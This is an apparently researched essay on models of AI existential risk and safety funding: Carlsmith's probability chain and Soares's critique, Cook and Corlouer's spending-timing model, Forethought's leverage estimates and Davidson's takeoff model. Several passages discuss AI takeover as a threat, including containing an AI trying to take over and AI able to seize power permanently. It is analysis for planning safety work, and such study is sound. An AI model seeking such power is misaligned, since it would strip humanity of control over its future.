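Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the steps are independent, the four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their median is 0.09 and their mean is 0.25. If both probabilities were known to be 0.5, the product would also be 0.25. Adding uncertainty therefore lowers the median by almost two thirds and leaves the mean unchanged.

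The overall probability of catastrophe is the mean. If there were 400 worlds, 100 for each combination, about 1 of the first hundred would end in catastrophe, 9 in each of the next two hundreds, and 81 in the last. That totals 100, or a quarter of the worlds, even though the risk is below a quarter in three worlds out of four.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the general rule:

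mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

When the MTAIR team started from Carlsmith's numbers and increased the uncertainty about each, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell because the team held the median of each input constant, which allowed the input's mean to change. Holding the inputs' means constant would have kept the mean risk from falling.

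In Bates's figures, the average survey answers multiply to 18.7%, almost twice the mean of the synthetic estimates. This is consistent with the rule, because those averages were also geometric means of odds, which answers near 100% can pull up just as answers near zero pull them down. With independent draws, the ordinary averages multiply to about 9.65%.

A funder who wants the best expected result needs the mean. In the two-step example, suppose a precaution would remove all the risk and costs the equivalent of 10 points of risk. A funder using the median of 9% would reject it, while one using the mean of 25% would accept it, for an average net gain of 15 points.

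The method works for aliens because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord were asking a different question. They wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars. Multiplying several uncertain factors may give a large average number of civilisations in the galaxy, but this average can come from a few possibilities in which there are millions. Explaining the paradox requires the probability that there are none, and uncertainty about the factors raises that probability whether or not it changes the mean.

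The spread of risks still matters to a funder who can learn more before acting. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one, and thought the most useful question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. In the two-step example, a funder who learned the true risk first would pay for the precaution only if the risk was 81%. The average gain would then be 71 ÷ 4, or 17.75 points, so the information is worth 2.75 points. This calculation assumes that research can reveal which values are right, but Bates's distribution came from differences of opinion, some of which may persist however much funders spend on research.

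### When the factors move together

Now suppose that the two steps always have the same probability, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The product is then either 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean is 0.41, compared with 0.25 when the steps are independent. This could happen if both steps depend on the same factor, such as how well governments respond to warnings.

The survey answers show signs of such a link. Bates later multiplied each respondent's own answers together, instead of mixing answers from different people. The arithmetic mean was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the synthetic estimates, and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3% instead of 1.6%. Missing answers may explain part of the difference. Respondents who were pessimistic about one step probably tended to be pessimistic about others too, and random mixing removes that pattern. Bates thought the change in the geometric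 mean was small compared with the other uncertainties. But the arithmetic mean is what matters for expected results, and the synthetic method gave a figure almost half below the one from respondents' own answers.

Whether a model should preserve this correlation depends on its cause. If pessimists have noticed something about the world that makes every step more dangerous, the model should preserve it. If they are just gloomy in general, the correlation partly reflects error shared across their estimates. The MTAIR model has no setting for correlation. Its team treats the inputs as independent, while acknowledging that the covariances are probably not zero.

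### Soares's objection to long chains

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He is also a critic of estimates that multiply a long chain of conditions. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

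Part of the mistake is estimating later steps without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that people handle AI carefully in half of all possible worlds, where each of two dangerous steps has a 10% chance, and carelessly in the other half, where each has a 90% chance. Someone who estimates each step separately will give both a 50% chance and multiply to get 25%. But if the earlier step has already happened, the world is 90% likely to be a careless one. The chance of the later step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and the correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%. This is the same result as for two factors that move together.

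Carlsmith stated his probabilities conditionally. He wrote that "things are looking dire" once AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage, but gave only a 40% chance that the problem would then grow into a takeover. It is hard to judge whether he adjusted enough for this condition, because he did not give an estimate without it.

People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't get a total above 53% from six steps or 35% from ten, whatever the evidence. A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, which is why Carlsmith considered the product of his six probabilities a lower bound.

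Carlsmith knew of these objections and replied that short arguments have the opposite weakness: they can hide conditions that must all hold. Some events do require many things to happen, and a possible bias in one method does not show that another is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to the systems causing a catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. He also reworded the claims in terms of avoiding disaster and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. But he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent, so he did not think the exercise removed much bias. A better test would give the long and short versions to separate groups of people new to both.

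A similar criticism applies to models that treat safety as several layers of protection. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines one such model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, and argues that even for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it might first seem.

Other errors push estimates up. The MTAIR team describes "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a predicted disaster. People can easily turn a warning that something will happen without countermeasures into a forecast that it will happen. Carlsmith allowed for countermeasures when he put the trillion-dollar and takeover claims well below 100%. Someone who used the same six steps without that allowance could overestimate the risk.

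### If survival needs every step

In Soares's own account, several things must all go right for humanity to avoid disaster. Many organisations are trying to build advanced AI, and a mistake by any one of them could be enough to cause disaster. Somebody would also have to build an aligned system and then quickly use it to end the danger. Survival in this account is conjunctive (it requires every condition to hold) and catastrophe is disjunctive (any one failure is enough), whereas Carlsmith's chain treats catastrophe as conjunctive.

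Uncertainty then has the opposite effect on the median. Suppose that survival requires two successes, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two probabilities are independent, survival has a mean probability of 0.25 and a median of 0.09. The mean risk of catastrophe is 75%, as it would be if both probabilities were known to be 0.5, but the median risk is 91%. An author who added uncertainty to this model and reported the median could conclude that the danger was greater than people thought. Correlation also has the opposite effect. If the two probabilities are always equal, the mean chance of survival rises to 0.41 and the mean risk falls to 59%.

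Rewording Carlsmith's claims as negatives does not produce this reversal. Giving "alignment will not be much harder" a probability of 60% is the same as giving "alignment will be much harder" a probability of 40%, and if the uncertainty about the two is also the same, so is the distribution of risk. The reversal requires a different set of conditions, based on a different view of how the world works.

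One objection to the survival chain is that it rules out surviving without a complete plan for lasting safety, as humanity did when it avoided nuclear war during the Cold War. Soares would answer that AI is different, because he expects alignment to be extremely difficult and takeoff to leave little time to fix mistakes. The MTAIR team concluded that a modeller should also be uncertain about the framing and could compare both kinds of model. They suggested a companion model in which success requires technical alignment, careful deployment decisions and coordination between developers. The workshop participants thought that Carlsmith's chain was biased towards optimism, but that replacing it with a survival chain would introduce a bias towards pessimism.

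### What the product implies for interventions

Because the estimate multiplies its six probabilities, cutting any one of them by the same proportion lowers the risk by the same amount. Reducing the probability of the alignment claim by a tenth, from 40% to 36%, lowers the risk from 5.1% to 4.6%, and so does reducing the incentives claim from 80% to 72%. A cut of 5 percentage points, however, has a larger effect on the risk when the claim's probability is lower. It reduces the risk by 12.5% when applied to a 40% claim, but by only 5.3% when applied to the 95% claim.

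Whether a funder should choose the 40% claims also depends on how much it costs to lower each probability. Suppose, with invented costs, that lowering the probability of the alignment claim by 5 points costs $30 million, and lowering the 95% claim by 5 points, perhaps through research on making a future under AI control less bad for everyone, costs $10 million. The alignment work removes 0.64 points of risk, or about 0.021 per million dollars. The other work removes only 0.27 points, but that is 0.027 per million dollars, so it ranks first. If it cost $15 million, it would rank second. Carlsmith's product doesn't include costs or estimates of how far anyone could move each factor, so ranking the options requires both from other sources.

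An intervention may also lower one factor and raise another, as confinement could in Baum and colleagues' model. In Carlsmith's chain, this can happen when an intervention prevents only the less dangerous disasters. For example, a monitoring scheme might stop some trillion-dollar disasters, but only ones that people would have contained anyway. The chance of such a disaster falls from 65% to 50%, but the remaining disasters are more dangerous, so the chance that they lead to a takeover rises from 40% to 52%, and the product is still 26%. A funder who kept the takeover figure at 40% would conclude that the scheme had cut the risk by 23%, when it had not reduced the risk at all. The scheme could even increase the risk, since Carlsmith expected smaller disasters to lead to recalls, new laws and better safety practices.

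How a funder should divide money also depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires every step. Suppose there are three steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. If catastrophe requires all three, the risk is 12.5%, and preventing any one of them eliminates it. If survival requires all three, the risk is 87.5%, and making one of them certain still leaves a 75% risk.

Smaller improvements also have different effects in the two chains. In the catastrophe chain, lowering one factor to 40% removes 2.5 points of risk, and lowering two removes 4.5. In the survival chain, raising one factor to 60% also removes 2.5 points, but raising two removes 5.5. Each improvement makes the next one less valuable in the catastrophe chain and more valuable in the survival chain. Two funders using different chains could therefore disagree about whether to back one line of work or several, even if they agree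 on what each project costs and how far it would move its factor.

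## Cook and Corlouer's model of when to spend money on AI safety

Funders must decide when to spend their money as well as how to divide it between projects. Cotton-Barratt's two models of 2015 gave different answers on whether to prepare first for early or late AI. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated a year-by-year spending schedule that anyone can recalculate with their own numbers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Tristan Cook worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with futures that contain vast suffering.

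The model has a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. The funder can invest this money for a return or spend it on preparation that may be out of date by the time AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that the funder should spend at least 5% of its capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that real funders were spending at most 3%.

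### Money, research and influence

The funder holds three stocks. Money is M. Research, R, is what the AI safety community could do to make AGI safe if it fully controlled the system, and includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence, I, is how much control the community has over the development of AGI, whether through personal connections or through laws. Each year the funder spends an amount x on research and an amount y on influence, both in millions of dollars. With Cook's central estimates filled in, the stocks change each year as follows:

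change in M = rM − x − y

change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R

change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The return r starts at 20%, because money in the effective altruism movement had been growing about that fast, and falls towards 8.5%, the historical return on American shares. The exponent of 0.3 on research spending produces steeply diminishing returns. Spending $200 million in a year buys 4.9 units of research, and $400 million buys only 6.0. The units are partly arbitrary, but the ratio between amounts of research strongly affects when to spend. Four years at $100 million buy 15.9 units, more than two and a half times as much as $400 million in a single year, so a funder who waits and then spends everything at once gets much less research for the same money.

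Returns to influence diminish even faster, and influence also loses a quarter of its value each year, as the developers whom the community knows lose ground to others. Research loses 3%. Having influence makes it easier to get more, because people trust an organisation with a good reputation, and the I^0.3 term represents this. Competition works the other way. The factor c is 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and eventually falls to 0.02, at which point influence costs fifty times what it did in 2015. (The published equation subtracts a decay rate that is already negative, which would make influence grow by itself. Cook gives a half-life of 2.8 years, so he evidently meant it to shrink.)

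The full equation for research has another term that makes research cheaper or more expensive as the stock of research grows. More research might split the problem into parts that many people can work on at once, or leave a few hard questions that only a few people can answer. Cook did not know which effect was larger and set the term to have no effect.

### From preparedness to the chance of success

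Research and influence combine into a single quantity, preparedness:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The weights make research somewhat more important. The 0.3 controls how well one stock can replace the other. At 1 they would be perfect substitutes, and at a large negative value the scarcer stock would limit the result. Cook chose 0.3 because he thought the problem was mainly technical but that solving it in practice would require influencing developers.

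The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives when preparedness is S, follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The user states the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, and the program calculates S₀ from it. "Success" can mean avoiding an existential catastrophe or any other goal the user chooses.

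The funder wants the largest possible total over all the years in which AGI might arrive:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

In this integral, p(t) is the user's probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, mostly to account for the chance of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. If there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives in 2035 and preparedness by then gives a 40% chance of success, that year contributes 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.77, or about 1.5 percentage points, where 0.77 is the discount factor for 2035. The integral is the usual sum over possible worlds, with one world for each arrival date and a whole spending plan as the intervention.

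Cook and Corlouer looked for the best plan using optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for making the best choices over time. Under the best plan, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved all add the same amount to U. If the last dollar saved added more, the funder could raise U by spending less this year. The equations have no exact solution, so a program searches for a numerical one, and Cook and Corlouer warn that it does not always find the best plan.

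Users can also add a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is a known time away, after which the funder can quickly spend part of its remaining money. Cook guessed that the warning would come half a year before AGI, because he estimated that a less cautious laboratory would be that far behind a leader that was holding back its system. He guessed that the funder could spend 10% of its money in that time. The main results assume that no warning comes.

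### The grid of timelines and difficulty

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for nine cases, which combine three AGI timelines with three difficulty settings. The timelines have a median arrival date of 2030, 2040 or 2050. If AGI arrives this year, the chance of success is 25% in the easy setting, 10% in the medium setting and 4% in the hard setting. The curve's steepness is 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. Each cell in the table gives the average share of capital to spend per year between 2022 and 2030, followed by the improvement in U over a plan that spends 4% a year forever.

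| | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%; gain 37.6% | 18%; gain 18.4% | 15%; gain 11.8% |
| Medium | 30%; gain 39.3% | 12%; gain 14.9% | 10%; gain 12.0% |
| Hard | 35%; gain 12.3% | 8%; gain 5.85% | 5%; gain 1.55% |

The spending shares are approximate. The least certain is the share for the hard case with a 2050 median, which Cook and Corlouer give as 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different passages. In every case, about half the money goes to research and half to influence.

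The gains are relative, so they can be small in absolute terms even where the recommended rate is far from 4%. If U is 10%, a gain of 1.55% raises it by only about 0.16 percentage points. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 and thinks safety is hard therefore loses almost nothing by spending 4% instead of the recommended rate. The comparison with 4% also makes the funders of 2022 look better than they should, because Cook and Corlouer estimate that they were spending less than that.

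That estimate depends on how much money funders had committed to AI risk, which they had not published. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion in total. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of the total was for AI, which gives a spending rate of at most 2.6%. If only a twentieth was for AI, $80 million would be 9% of the relevant capital, above the recommendation for both of the later hard cases. The claim that funders were spending too little therefore depends on this guess as well as on the model.

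### Why difficulty raises spending in one column and lowers it in another

Making the problem harder raises the recommended spending rate from 25% to 35% if AGI is likely by 2030, but lowers it from 15% to about 5% if the median AGI date is 2050. Cook and Corlouer note this reversal without explaining it in detail, but the S-shaped curve may explain it.

The slope of the curve is l × Q × (1 − Q). At a 50% chance of success that is 0.25 × l, and at 5% it is 0.0475 × l. On a curve of given steepness, a unit of preparedness is therefore worth about five times more in the middle than near the bottom. Putting the grid's settings into the formula gives these chances of success:

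| Preparedness added since 2022 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 20 units | 95% | 45% | 10% |
| 40 units | 99.9% | 86% | 24% |
| 60 units | almost 100% | 98% | 46% |

On the easy curve, the first 20 units bring nearly all the benefit. On the hard curve, successive blocks of 20 units add 6, 13 and 22 points, so preparation is most worthwhile for a funder who can do a lot of it before AGI arrives.

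With a median arrival date of 2030, AGI will probably arrive this decade, so money saved for the 2040s is likely to come too late. On the hard curve, extra spending also keeps helping, so the funder spends fast. On the easy curve, a smaller effort is enough, and the funder can keep some money to replace influence as it decays, in case AGI arrives later than expected.

With a median AGI date of 2050, the funder on the hard curve has time to save. Spending in 2022 buys units on the flat part of the curve, and less than a thousandth of the influence it buys will be left by 2050. Money saved in 2022 more than quadruples by 2040, even at 8.5% a year. Cook and Corlouer describe the same behaviour in a funder with little money, who saves to reach the steep part later. On the easy curve the steep part is already close, so the funder gains less by waiting, and early spending also protects against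 AGI that arrives earlier than expected.

The advice to spend slowly when safety is hard and AGI is distant comes largely from assuming an S-shaped curve, which nobody has measured. A model built on Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns would have no flat stretch at the start, so it would not give the same reason to save up for the steep part. The hard setting also combines a low starting chance with a shallow curve, and the grid does not separate their effects.

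Cook and Corlouer's model seldom supports a common argument among people who expect AGI soon, that they can do little if it comes early and should prepare for the less likely worlds in which it comes late. In one case where the model does support this, the median AGI date is 2030, the chance of success today is only 0.1%, the discount rate is 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence. The opposite strategy, spending fast even though AGI is probably distant, makes sense when research cannot replace influence and influence either decays quickly or soon becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought this strategy deserved more study, since funders can only pursue it now.

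### What happens when the inputs change

The model's starting capital is $4 billion, which gives a U (roughly the chance of success after discounting) of 0.317. Another $400 million raises U to 0.332, a gain of 1.5 points, or a little under 0.004 of a point per million dollars. Increasing starting capital from $400 million to $2 billion adds about 8 points per extra billion, while increasing it from $6 billion to $40 billion adds less than 1 point per extra billion. The S-curve's increasing returns don't show up in these totals because the diminishing returns to spending outweigh them. A richer funder should still spend a larger share of its capital each year, because it can go straight to the steep part of the curve.

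A higher discount rate raises early spending, and slower growth of capital lowers it. Even when Cook and Corlouer assumed that capital grew only 5% a year, the recommended spending rate was higher than funders' actual rate. If research and influence are very poor substitutes, the funder has to spend quickly on influence, because it is in shorter supply. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research. Spending also rises whether research gets cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates. Cook and Corlouer couldn't explain why it rises when research gets more expensive and planned to investigate.

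They also varied the exponents on spending. Weaker diminishing returns led to faster spending, which they found unsurprising, but a higher exponent also makes the funder much more productive. $200 million a year buys 2.2 units of research with an exponent of 0.15, 4.9 with 0.3 and 10.9 with 0.45. In this model, a funder who can reach the steep part of the curve sooner spends faster anyway.

Adding a warning before AGI raises U by 36% if the funder can then spend 10% of its money over six months, and by 56% if it can spend 20% over a year. It also increases spending before the warning, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected. In the LessWrong forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, they speculate that a warning acts like extra starting money.

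### Trammell's objections

Phil Trammell, whose earlier models of patient philanthropy Cook and Corlouer cite, read part of the work and sent several pages of comments. He thought an optimisation like this was largely the right approach for somebody who controls the whole budget. But he found errors that he thought were large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable, and he advised anyone who wanted to use the model to check its details first.

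One error made the comparison between spending before and after the warning depend on whether money was counted in millions or billions of dollars. Cook expected money to do little for research in the last months, so he lowered the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05 for the warning period. At $400 million a year, 400^0.3 is 6.0 and 400^0.05 is 1.35, so the warning period yields less than a quarter as much research, as he intended. If the same sum is written as 0.4 billion, 0.4^0.3 is 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 is 0.96, so the warning period yields a quarter more. Changing the unit of money would only have rescaled the unit of research if both periods had used the same exponent.

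Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning. He added that the problem did not reverse the intended effect, because he had counted money in millions and the funder had thousands of millions. He planned to use one exponent throughout in a future version and multiply the result by a constant in the warning period. In a later comment, he still called the implementation "subtly problematic" and wrote that he had not recalculated the results.

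The reply holds for the nine-case grid but not for the finding that a warning increases earlier spending. Cook seems to have expected the opposite, because he wrote that the main results probably recommend spending too much before a warning if funders will have many good opportunities after it. Even the direction of the effect is in doubt until somebody repeats the test with a corrected formula.

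Trammell also objected that there is more than one funder. If one foundation spends more on safety research, another may spend less, and AI developers may change their own plans in response. Each funder then has to predict what the others will do, which makes the problem a game instead of an optimisation. Games quickly become too hard to solve as the modeller adds detail. Trammell had treated the timing of spending as a simple game in his own work, which partly explains why he reached different conclusions. He was not sure which simplification was better for AI safety.

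Cook called this a fair point. He had started the project thinking of work to prevent vast suffering, which had essentially one large funder, and he accepted that the assumption fits existential risk less well. He still thought it was good enough, because AI safety funders share a goal and he doubted that their work changed developers' behaviour much. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the grid, which assigns half the money to influencing developers.

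### What the equations leave out

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress whom Cook and Corlouer thank for his comments, thought an improvement of up to 35% looked like an easy win for the whole community, but small compared with other mistakes the community might be making. Lowering the standard for grants enough to spend that much seemed to him clearly a terrible idea, so he thought something in the model had to be wrong. Asked whether he expected the extra spending to achieve nothing or to do harm, he chose harm, because the movement might get a reputation for wasting money.

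The equations cannot represent such harm because x^0.3 always rises with x, so another dollar always buys some research. Cook and Corlouer recognised that funders had too few people to assess grants and too few large projects worth paying for, and that both shortages might ease if funders helped new projects to start. Returns would then diminish less steeply in later years, but the model keeps the exponents fixed. They also mentioned, but did not build, a version in which a funder gets more for its money by scaling up slowly than by scaling up quickly.

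The model also leaves out research by anyone other than the funder, which Cook and Corlouer considered probably its greatest weakness, especially for long timelines. They reasoned that the omission does not matter if outsiders do little research, and that the funder's schedule does not matter if outsiders do a great deal. The effect of a moderate amount depends on the curve. On the hard curve, it could move the world from the flat part to the steep part by 2040, which would make the funder's later spending more valuable. On the easy curve, it could bring the chance of success close to 100% and make later spending nearly worthless. A user can imitate outside research by letting the stock grow by itself or by raising the discount rate, though they considered both poor approximations.

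In the model, spending does not affect AGI timelines either, even though the funder can buy influence, including new laws. Cook and Corlouer thought funders could do little to delay AGI if it was close, but were less sure about later dates. The model also leaves out the possibility that spending could bring AGI forward by drawing attention and investment to the technology.

The model has about 40 parameters. Cook chose the central values. He wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more", and that Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. His 90% range for starting capital is $1 billion to $15 billion.

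### Other versions of the calculation

In November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation that draws nearly all the parameters from distributions. He looked for the simple rule that did best on average across the draws. Among plans with a constant annual spending rate, the best rates were between 4% and 6%. Among plans whose rate changes once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% a year before then and about 6% afterwards. Cook took this as further evidence that funders were spending too little, but it is much weaker support for spending more than most of the grid's results, since the grid's 4% baseline plan is within the best range. The simulation used few samples, so these figures are preliminary too.

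Cook and Corlouer built an alternative model in which the funder draws on a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, to produce things that are immediately useful but soon lose their value, such as safety measures on current systems. They call this "crunching". With a 2030 median, the funder should crunch 5% to 10% of its capacity each year, and with later medians no more than about 3%. They say this model supports their main finding, but its rates are hard to compare with the 3% that funders were spending, because crunching excludes the work of building capacity.

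In this version, the heaviest crunching begins after the single most likely year for AGI. This follows from the arithmetic, although one reader took it as a possible sign that the model was wrong. If capacity grows by 20% from one year to the next while the chance of AGI arriving that year falls by 5%, waiting another year allows a much larger effort at a time when AGI is only slightly less likely to arrive.

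Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder gains by learning the right timelines rather than continuing to follow the wrong plan. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines and learns that they are short gains 40% in U. One who makes the opposite correction gains 20%. In the model, then, expecting timelines to be too long is a worse mistake than expecting them to be too short.

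Money left over when AGI arrives has no value in Cook and Corlouer's model, which favours spending it before then. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a separate model in which all donors again act as one, but choose once a decade and still benefit from money they have left after AGI. Its donors also spend faster when timelines are shorter. The same was true in an earlier draft where leftover money was worthless, but donors spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, and sometimes all of it. The direction of the advice may therefore depend less on this assumption than the percentages do.

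### The FTX fortune

Cook derived the $4 billion from estimates of wealth dated 6 October 2022. The estimates were $17 billion for Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, $8.2 billion for Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and $7.1 billion for others. Cook assumed that roughly 15% of the total was for AI risk. He and Corlouer published the model on 24 October, and FTX collapsed within weeks.

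Without Bankman-Fried, the $32.3 billion total becomes $15.3 billion, and 15% of that is $2.3 billion. In the test of starting capital, a funder with half the original $4 billion had a U of 0.219 instead of 0.317. Cook had also used the $32.3 billion total to estimate growth of 21% a year since 2015, when the movement had about $10 billion, but growth from $10 billion to $15.3 billion over seven years is only about 6% a year. Less capital and slower growth both lower the recommended rate of spending, while shorter timelines raise it. Cook told Trammell that he hoped to write a follow-up with less funding and shorter timelines.

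Economists have separately modelled how much an entire society, rather than a group of donors, should spend on AI safety, using much larger sums.

### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

Apart from the discount, Cook and Corlouer value a success equally whenever it happens. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a later analysis by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, drops that assumption. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" is how much good a given effort does if a scenario occurs. To choose where to put effort, a funder would still have to multiply leverage by the scenario's probability, which Forethought leaves to the reader.

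People who favour working on short timelines usually argue that the risk of an AI takeover is higher in those worlds and that fewer people are working on it. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and V the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale from 0 to 1. An effort that changes P₀ to P₁ and V₀ to V₁ achieves

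gain = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

Work against takeover contributes through the first term, and work to improve the future, such as preventing a coup carried out with AI, contributes through the second. Each kind of work is worth more in scenarios where the other problem is likely to turn out well.

Two Forethought researchers each estimated V₀ by multiplying four probabilities, all assuming no takeover. These were the probabilities that a tiny group does not seize control of nearly all resources, that no other global catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have power, and that these people neither settle on mistaken values too early nor fail to bargain with people who want other things.

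| Value of the future without takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| The other | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The value is low in 2027 mainly because of the danger of extreme concentration of power, since progress would probably be sudden and institutions would have little time to respond. It is low in 2045 mainly because China or another authoritarian state is more likely to lead. On these figures, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. If 2035 were also twice as likely as 2027, the equivalent cut in the 2027 scenario would be about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

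Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably clear the lower of those bars, because takeover risk is higher in 2027 and few other people would have had time to work on it. It is less convinced that funders do, because a field with two years to prepare cannot train enough people or start enough projects to use tens of billions of dollars well. It therefore advises funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. It tentatively favours 2045 for work on improving the future, because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover in that scenario and so to benefit from the improvement.

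The advice to funders conflicts with the grid, where the recommended spending rate for a 2030 median is 25% to 35% of capital a year. They differ partly because Cook and Corlouer's funder can multiply its budget overnight and lose nothing except through the fixed exponent, while Forethought expects good projects to take years to build. Cook also assumed that money would buy very little research just before the most advanced systems arrive. Forethought thinks that if progress is slow enough, funders may then be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research about as well as humans, which would be a good reason to save money for that period. Cook and Corlouer's model can represent that view if the user raises the returns in the warning period, the part of the model that Trammell found faulty.

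Forethought's numbers are no more reliable than Cook's. The two researchers' estimates differ by a factor of three to five. Both rank 2035 first, but they used the same four factors, so their rankings are not fully independent. They initially expected the future to look better the later AI arrived, but changed their minds during the exercise, largely because of China. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

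## Davidson's compute-based model of takeoff speed

Cook guessed that funders would get about half a year's warning before AGI arrived. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) tried to calculate how long the approach to AGI would last. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website with a "playground" where anyone can change the parameters and see new results. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the playground.

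Davidson measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from reorganising their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI copies that would replace the people. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson thinks AI at the 100% level could very likely take power from humanity permanently if it wanted to.

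### Distance divided by speed

The training requirement is the amount of computation that would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 arithmetic operations, about 300 billion times as many as a large training run had used when he wrote. He adapted the estimate from a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had started from comparisons with the human brain. Because algorithms have improved since 2020, the model compares this requirement with effective compute:

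effective compute in the largest training run = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The effective-compute gap is how many times more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, which puts the 20% level at 10^32 operations. He thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

The evidence for the size of the gap is weak. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap of one or two orders of magnitude, because a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, and a brain ten times larger would add about 120 if the pattern held that far. If the hardest tasks require training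 on work that lasts months instead of seconds, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows tenfold a year. AI then crosses a 10,000-fold gap in four years. If automation doubles this rate from one order of magnitude a year to two, the crossing takes two years. In practice, growth would accelerate gradually. If the rate is 1 order of magnitude a year for the first factor of ten, then 1.5, 2 and 3 for the next three, the four stretches take 12, 8, 6 and 4 months. The whole gap takes two and a half years, and the last two factors of ten take only ten months of that.

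### The loop

At each time step, the program calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and looks up how many tasks AI can perform. AI takes over those tasks in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms. The economy grows, so there is more money for chips, and faster research improves both chips and algorithms. The next training run is therefore larger, and AI can perform more tasks.

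Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The people who used to do them can move to the other half, which doubles the human effort on each remaining task. If AI at least matches the old human output on its half, total output doubles. Running many more copies raises output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess at the strength of this bottleneck, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x), with just enough AI to replace the workers, and 1/(1 − x)³, with unlimited AI.

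| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Davidson applies the same reasoning to research. The full model adds machinery and, for research on algorithms, chips for running experiments. Neither people nor AI can replace these inputs. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra machinery would multiply world output by about 6 and progress in chip research by about 100.

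In Davidson's model, the growth rates of spending change when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, which he takes as the point where the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. He does not model why investors spend what they do, but Epoch later did in its GATE model.

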